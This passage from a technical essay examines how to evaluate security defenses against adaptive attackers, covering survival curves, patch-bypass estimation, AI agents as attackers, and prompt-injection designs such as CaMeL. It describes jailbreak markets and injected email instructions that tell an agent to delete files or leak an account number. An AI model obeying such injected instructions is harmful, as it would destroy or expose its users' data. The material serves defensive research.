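An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the attempts are not independent, and later ones usually work better. Some goals are also much easier than others. Suppose that attackers make 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and that 2% of all attempts succeed. They may have reached all 100 goals, each only on the last attempt, or just two goals, each on every attempt. The success rate after 50 attempts could therefore be 100% or 2%. To measure it, a tester has to allow 50 attempts at each goal and record which attempt first succeeds.

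Attempts also differ in how much money or time they take. A chatbot query may cost less than a cent, while an expert may spend a day on one exploit. An alternative score is the money or time spent before the first bypass, but this is undefined for a defense that is never broken. If one of 100 patches is bypassed after an hour and the other 99 are never bypassed, the average time to first bypass leaves out those 99 and comes to one hour, which makes a very good set of patches look terrible.

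The share of defenses that survive at each budget avoids this problem because it includes the unbroken ones:

$$R(b) = \frac{\text{defenses with no verified bypass after spending } b}{\text{all defenses tested}}.$$

The same curve works for a single defense with many attack goals. In the invented figures below, which filter is better depends on how persistent the attacker is.

| Attempts per goal | Goals still protected by filter A | Goals still protected by filter B |
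|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 85% | 84% |
| 100 | 30% | 75% |

Filter B might offer no protection against a few kinds of message but be very hard to get past with any other kind. A company that compared the filters only on single attempts would choose filter A.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar curve for image classifiers, using the size of the permitted change instead of the attacker's spending. They extend the curve until every attack succeeds, which must happen eventually because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with a different one. A curve for patches need not reach zero, because an attacker can't bypass a sound patch no matter how much they spend.

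Researchers disagree about how much the attacker's effort should count. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats effort as a useful measure because developers can use it to set a threshold for releasing a model.

Clymer and colleagues show how this could work. Each member of the red team produces a curve of time spent against harmful requests fulfilled. The testers grade every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unprotected model would give. They then combine the curves with an estimate of how long a novice would keep trying. If $w(t)$ is the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend and $p(t)$ is the chance of causing the harm within that time, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

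$$P = \int p(t)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

Safeguards lower $p(t)$ because the novice has to spend some of the time getting past them. For instance, if a project takes 100 hours with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards takes another 60, the safeguards stop everyone who would give up between 100 and 160 hours. But experts have to estimate how long people would keep trying, so the risk figure may be much less certain than the red team's measurements.

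The effort needed for the first success may also be a poor guide to the effort needed for the rest. A universal jailbreak turns any forbidden question into one the model will answer, so the attacker needs to obtain it only once. A novice could also buy one. The hypothetical developer watches black markets and buys jailbreaks whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. For an attacker who buys a jailbreak, the market price is a better measure of cost than the time the red team needed.

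### One hundred patches

In a hypothetical example, an AI system writes patches for 100 vulnerabilities, and 97 of them stop the original exploit. A second attacker reads these 97 patches and gets past 18. A test that only replays the original exploits would score the system at 97. Subtracting the bypasses gives 79, but that score is accurate only if every patch the attacker couldn't break is sound.

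The testers had also mixed in 50 patches that they had deliberately made incomplete. The attacker, who didn't know which ones these were, got past 30 of them. Its detection rate is therefore 30 out of 50, or 0.6. If it is equally good at finding gaps in the AI system's patches, the 18 bypasses are about 60% of the incomplete patches, whose number is

$$\hat N = \frac{18}{0.6} = 30.$$

The best estimate is that 67 of the 97 patches are sound and 30 are incomplete, including about 12 that the attacker missed. Doctors use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases.

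Luck affects both the 18 and the 30 out of 50. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.6}{18} + \frac{1-0.6}{30}} \approx 0.19.$$

The first term comes from the attacks on the real patches and the second from the trial with the incomplete ones. The 95% interval is then about 21 to 43 incomplete patches, leaving 54 to 76 sound ones. A larger trial would shrink only the second term.

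This interval does not cover mistakes in the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that the deliberately incomplete patches are as hard to break as the real ones. A patch made incomplete by deleting an obvious check is probably easier to break than a real one. If the attacker's detection rate on the real patches were only 0.4, 45 of them would be incomplete and 52 sound. If it were 0.9, 20 would be incomplete and 77 sound.

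Old fixes that turned out to be incomplete, such as the 2016 path check in plexus-utils, make more realistic trial patches, but an AI attacker's training data may describe them. The collection also probably contains too many easy gaps, because it includes only gaps that somebody found. No trial can correct for a kind of gap that is missing from the trial patches.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker had the same budget, feedback and information in both parts of the test, and that all 18 bypasses are real. If errors in the test software produced three of them, the estimate would fall from 30 to 25. Testers can look for such errors by including some patches they are confident are sound. A reported success against one of these would mean that either the test was faulty or the patch was not sound after all.

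### When only the attacker improves

A defender's score can fall even when the defense doesn't change. In the same example, suppose a new attacker has a detection rate of 0.9. It finds 27 of the 30 gaps in the same patches, and the number of patches with no known bypass falls from 79 to 70. The table also includes a third case, in which the patches improve too.

| Patches | Attacker | Incomplete patches | Detection rate | Bypassed | No known bypass |
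|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 79 |
| Old | New | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 70 |
| New | New | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 79 |

Between the first row and the last, the AI system eliminates a third of its incomplete patches, but its score stays the same. This could easily happen in practice, because a new model often serves as both the patcher and the attacker. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the new model was no better at writing patches.

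A related problem is that scores comparing a model's offensive and defensive ability can reward weak attacking. Heldt and colleagues subtract each system's attack score from its repair score, and a positive result is supposed to mean that the system favors defenders. In their five unpublished environments, Claude Code with Opus 5 and OpenCode with Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average repair score, 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus 5 scored 0.600 as an attacker and Gemini scored 0.044, so the result is −0.38 for Opus 5 and +0.17 for Gemini. Gemini's result is positive only because its attack score is so low.

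Heldt and colleagues point out a similar case in their results for 209 published vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 175 of the vulnerabilities and exploited 161, while GPT-5.5 repaired 178 and exploited 201. GPT-5.5 was slightly better at repair, yet its repair rate minus its exploit rate is −11.0 percentage points, compared with +6.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Repair and exploitation also have different scoring criteria, so a difference of zero would not show that attackers and defenders were evenly matched.

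Reporting attack and repair separately and changing one side at a time is more informative. To compare two patchers, testers can run the same attacker at the same budget on both sets of patches. To compare two attackers, they can use the same frozen patches. This requires people to keep old defenses working. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish the exact model they tested along with its code, and to quote an older defense's accuracy under the strongest attack since then. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy and later attackers reduced it to 80%, researchers would compare a new defense against the 80% figure.

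### AI agents as attackers

Human experts are expensive and vary in skill, so it is hard to have the same attacker test hundreds of defenses. An AI agent could do this cheaply if it were good enough. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could automate them.

The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image defenses from 46 research papers, and 24 simplified defenses from a course that teaches people to attack them. An agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual limits so that the model misclassifies them. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its normal level. Carlini and colleagues don't limit the attacker's budget, but they ask testers to report it. They also prefer to plot a curve of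 every defense's accuracy under attack rather than report a single average, because the average can be the same whether attacks slightly weaken many defenses or completely defeat a few.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defense running in a standard form, makes it possible to compute a gradient, tries an attack that takes a single step along that gradient, and extends the attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on the real defenses, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so it broke about 21% of them.

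Most failures came before any real attack began, often because the agent couldn't get messy research code to work. No model broke any of the 16 defenses that use an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. When a defense had a gradient that was useless to the attacker, the agent never found a correct way around it. Working around such gradients is what makes an attack adaptive, and it is how researchers broke many of the image defenses described earlier. Giving the agent a published paper that explained how to break the defense didn't help much.

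Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses (75%), compared with 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it did worse on the real ones. (The paper's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real defenses vary between 6 and 9 of the 51.) A tester who had used only the simplified defenses would have picked the wrong attacker and greatly overestimated its skill. Trial patches carry the same risk if they are too simple. The success rate on the real defenses isn't quite a detection rate, because some of those defenses may be sound.

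The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so a developer could afford to run an agent on every new version of a defense. But these agents were so weak that most defenses would have survived whether or not they were good.

These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. GPT-5.5's 201 working exploits cover 96% of the published vulnerabilities in that test, though some exploits may have been in its training data. AI attackers still vary widely in skill. In the unpublished environments of Heldt and colleagues, seven combinations of model and agent software had average attack scores ranging from 0.04 to 0.60. Surviving the weakest of these would be very little evidence that a patch works. Testers who use AI attackers can reduce the risk of accepting a bad patch by running several different agents, measuring each one's detection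 rate on realistic incomplete patches, and counting a patch as broken if any agent gets past it.

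## When is a test against fixed attacks enough?

Running several AI agents against a defense takes hours and some money, and many developers change their software every day. Replaying a stored set of attacks takes minutes, so a developer can do it after every change. Two companies that run the same set on their filters can also compare the results without differences in attacker skill affecting the comparison.

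Stored attacks are particularly useful for catching old flaws that return, such as the one Apple reintroduced in Safari. If a defense fails against a simple fixed template, as Spotlighting did, testing it against an adaptive attacker can also be unnecessary.

### What a fixed test can prove

| Claim | Does a fixed test support it? |
|---|---|
| This version stops these 300 attacks | Yes |
| The latest change did not bring back a known flaw | Yes, for flaws that the stored attacks trigger |
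| Filter A stops more of these attacks than filter B | Yes, but the order may be different for other attacks |
| The filter stops nearly all attacks made with a certain public tool | Yes, if the set is a recent random sample of those attacks |
| The defense fails within its own threat model | Yes, if a stored attack that the threat model permits succeeds |
| Attackers will need much more time or money | No |
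| An attacker who studies the defense will fail | No |

The claim about a public tool is often the most useful to a company. Suppose a company draws 300 messages at random from all the spam that one popular program sent this month, and its filter stops every one. The company can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that program's messages this month would get through. It has to collect the messages independently of the filter, because any filter would look perfect if tested only on messages it had caught. The claim no longer applies once the program's author releases a new version.

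Fixed tests are harder to repeat and score on language models than on classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with classifiers. A misclassified image is easy to count, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Testers usually leave this to another model, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless to the attacker. If a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers. Developers also update hosted models without notice, so a tester who reruns the same 300 jailbreaks next week may be testing a different model. These problems affect adaptive tests too.

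### Do real attackers adapt?

If attackers only reuse known tools, testing against a recent fixed set of attacks measures most of the danger. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers of machine-learning systems mostly guess or use simple tricks. Several of the researchers worked at companies that run such systems, including Meta and Norton. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

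In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that clearly involved adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small subset of the others used decades-old evasion techniques.

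Attackers may also get too little feedback to adapt. Facebook's spam detector has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop people who send large numbers of requests. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not learn which change to a message made the difference. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't easily query. It reports that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade one, though it cites earlier work by Apruzzese for this rather than new field data.

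However, an attacker can adapt without gradients. In a 2021 contest, people had to alter ten phishing sites so that each looked the same in a browser but seven detectors classified it as legitimate. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, a site evaded a detector if the detector scored it below 0.1, and a complete solution needed at least 70 queries, one for each pair of site and detector. The winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and both were adaptive attackers in the sense used here. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an even simpler approach, which is to try random changes and keep the best.

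In software, by contrast, the evidence suggests that attackers do adapt, including the SharePoint attacks and Google's count of zero-day variants. Comparable figures for jailbreaks and prompt injections are hard to find. Incident reports leave out attacks that nobody noticed, which may include the cleverest ones. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the claim in their title. Their evidence also predates AI agents that, for a couple of dollars, can read a patch and search for a bypass, so adaptation is probably more common now than it was in 2022.

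### Objections to adaptive testing

No practical defense can resist an attacker with unlimited resources, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that the purpose of security is to increase the resources an attacker needs. Nearly every defense would therefore fail a test that set no limit on those resources. But the attackers who broke the language-model defenses described earlier had limited resources, and many of their successes took only a few dozen queries. Cryptographers limit the attacker's computation and, as Nasr and colleagues explain, usually define security against every attacker within that limit. Testers of filters or patches can define security in the same way.

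The assumption that the attacker knows the design is easier to criticize. A spammer can't download Facebook's detector, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defenses that work only against poorly informed attackers, because such attackers are more common. But the assumption is realistic for patches, since anyone who installs an update can compare the new program with the old one. Secrecy may also help less than expected, as MELON usually failed even against a search that used no information about its design. Rando and colleagues argue that secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding weaknesses before attackers do. A company that keeps its system secret could test it against attackers who know the design and attackers who don't, and publish both results.

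Results also depend on the tester's skill. Even automated attacks need careful settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that papers on new image attacks often compare them with older ones under different settings and budgets, which can unfairly favor one attack, and it proposes a common test. Comparing attacks is harder for language models because the strongest attacks often come from people, as Rando and colleagues point out. But skill matters mainly when an attack fails, and testers can measure it by trying the same attacker on defenses with known gaps.

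Adaptive testing has no definite end, because someone may always think of another attack. A developer deciding whether to release a product can stop when the budget runs out, without having found every attack. The developer then adds each bypass to a fixed set of attacks and reruns that set after later changes. For research, Rando and colleagues recommend smaller problems with clear limits. One example is jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length, a limit like the one on pixel changes in image attacks. This excludes most real jailbreaks, but it would let researchers tell whether defenses were improving on the problem they had chosen. Rando and colleagues think newer models resist average attacks better but have barely improved against the worst ones.

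### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

Some companies may not need a robust model at all. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate how much accuracy it is worth giving up for one. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If every mistake costs the same, the two models are equally good when

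$$z = pA.$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, $z$ is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Robust training can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as standard training. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies against it.

The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs $r$ times as much, the same model gives

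$$z = \frac{r\,pA}{1-p+rp}.$$

For $r = 10$, the company could give up 8.7 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues give the example of loans, where an honest borrower may return money paid out by mistake but a criminal may have moved it abroad. The calculation also treats $p$ as fixed, but criminals who discover that an attack works will probably use it more often, which raises $p$.

A defense that only makes attacks take more effort can be worth having, but a fixed test can't measure how much more. MetaSecAlign, for example, stopped the fixed template nearly every time, but the adaptive search needed only a couple of dozen extra queries against it.

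The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In the phishing contest, the winning team used fewer queries than the other team described above but was the last of all the teams to submit its solution, while the third-placed team submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those three counted the attackers' own work.

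### Randomized smoothing

For some image classifiers, a proof can cover every permitted attack, including those nobody has thought of. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give one for a system that makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise and $p_A$ a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If $p_A$ is above one half, no attacker can change the label by moving the image less than

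$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies as a cat. A tester can then be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that label is at least 90%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, $R$ is about 0.64.

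The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. If the attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the probability of "cat" can fall no lower than $\Phi(1.28 - d/\sigma)$. At a distance of 0.5, it is still at least 61%, so the label stays "cat". At 0.8, it could be as low as 37%, and the label might change. This bound holds regardless of the network's structure or what the attacker knows about it.

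But the certified distance is small. With $R = 0.64$, an attacker could change 100 pixels by about 16 of 255 brightness levels. The attackers in the image studies described earlier could often change every pixel by 0.031, which for a typical ImageNet picture is a distance of about 12. Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 0.5 and for 12% at a distance of 3. Their models classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly in the first case and 44% in the second. Accuracy fell because the stronger noise needed for larger distances also hides useful detail. Later systems have probably done better.

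Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds to compute. In everyday use, the system can label a picture in 0.15 seconds from 100 noisy copies, but it abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified distance can force close votes and so prevent the system from answering. The proof also doesn't cover larger changes, such as rotating the picture. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so the certified label may be wrong, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

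### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

For prompt injection, a developer can limit what an injected instruction can do, even if the model obeys it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any harmful action. CaMeL, one of the best-known designs of this kind, takes the sequence of actions only from the user's request.

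Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. In CaMeL, a planning model that receives only this request writes a short program that reads the email, uses a second model with no tools to extract the address, and sends the report there. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the program won't delete them, because it has no step for that. An instruction in the email could still make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from, and a policy can require the user's approval before the agent sends anything to an address taken from an email.

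Someone has to write that policy. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems depend on rules specified in advance, and asks where these rules should come from. A policy that allows any address would let the attacker receive the report. One that requires approval at every step would annoy users, who might start approving everything.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what agents with a fixed plan can guarantee. The proofs compare a real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys an injected instruction. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the imaginary one. In one example, an agent looks up its user's account number and then summarizes an email that tells it to open a web address containing that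 number. The attacker gets the number if the agent can still open web pages, but the attempt fails if a monitor withdraws that tool when the agent reads the email.

Dongol proves that this works in general. By the time the agent first reads untrusted material, a monitor must have permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. The agent is then secure whatever the material says, provided that each injected instruction makes only one call and that the model doesn't use secrets or the monitor's answers to decide when to obey. The proof also assumes that the software running the plan is trustworthy.

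The monitor may also stop the agent from doing its job. If it withdraws the ability to send messages, the agent can't reply to an email it has just read. An agent that can't do anything also counts as secure, so testers have to check separately that it completes ordinary tasks. A fixed set of tasks is enough for a basic check.

Letting the user approve the exact text of each reply restores the ability to answer, but it can create a narrower leak. An attacker might inject an instruction to send a secret in place of the approved reply. The monitor blocks this unless the secret and the reply are identical, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who can time the messages therefore learns whether the secret matches the reply, though the messages alone reveal nothing.

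The proofs cover only leaks. They don't cover mistakes by the planning model, injections that make the agent do damage without revealing anything, or agents that choose each step after reading the result of the last one. Many general-purpose agents choose steps this way because they can't know in advance what they will find. CaMeL's fixed plan can prevent an injected instruction from adding a deletion, but no safe plan can be set in advance for a request such as "do whatever Bob's email asks".

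### Proofs about programs

Formal verification extends this approach to ordinary code. A developer states in logic what the program must do or avoid, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets this requirement for every input. For the earlier image program, the requirement could be that every copied pixel lands inside the reserved memory. If the program reserves space for $n$ pixels and the file contains $k$, the program copies pixels numbered 0 to $k-1$. A patch that refuses the file unless $k \le n$ meets the requirement, because every pixel number is then below $n$.

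If the patch refuses only a width of zero, the proof fails because that check doesn't imply $k \le n$. Many tools would then report a counterexample, such as a file with a height of zero and one pixel, so the developer would find the bypass without having to think of it first.

The proof depends on an accurate description of the machine. Suppose the program reserves memory using 32-bit arithmetic, but the patch calculates the limit in 64-bit arithmetic. For an image with a declared width and height of 65,536 pixels, the 32-bit product wraps around to zero, so the program reserves no memory while the patch allows over four billion pixels. A proof that treated both products as ordinary whole numbers would miss this error. The requirement may also be incomplete, since a program that refuses every file would satisfy it.

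Writing such proofs takes a lot of work. Dongol's proofs take about 31,600 lines to cover the general theory and 25 small example agents, and they concern simplified models rather than the code of working agents. Developers therefore tend to reserve full verification for small components whose failure would do serious damage, such as cryptographic code or the core of an operating system. An attacker can still look for flaws in the code around the verified part.

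### Memory-safe languages

Writing the program in a memory-safe language, such as Java or Rust, is an easier way to rule out one large class of flaws. These languages check that a program stays within the memory it has reserved, partly before it runs and partly while it runs. The file with a width of zero could then make the image program stop with an error, but could not make it overwrite other memory. The developer doesn't have to write a proof or anticipate the height of zero.

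This protection assumes that the compiler and the supporting software are correct. It doesn't cover code where the developer has switched off the checks, or libraries written in C. The vulnerability in mruby is an example. Ruby programmers normally don't manage memory themselves, but mruby is written in C. Rewriting a large C program is expensive and can introduce new mistakes, and the checks may make it somewhat slower.

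Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic errors. The incomplete path check in plexus-utils and the Spring AI flaw were both in Java, a memory-safe language. Stopping the image program with a bad file may also be enough for an attacker if other people depend on the service.
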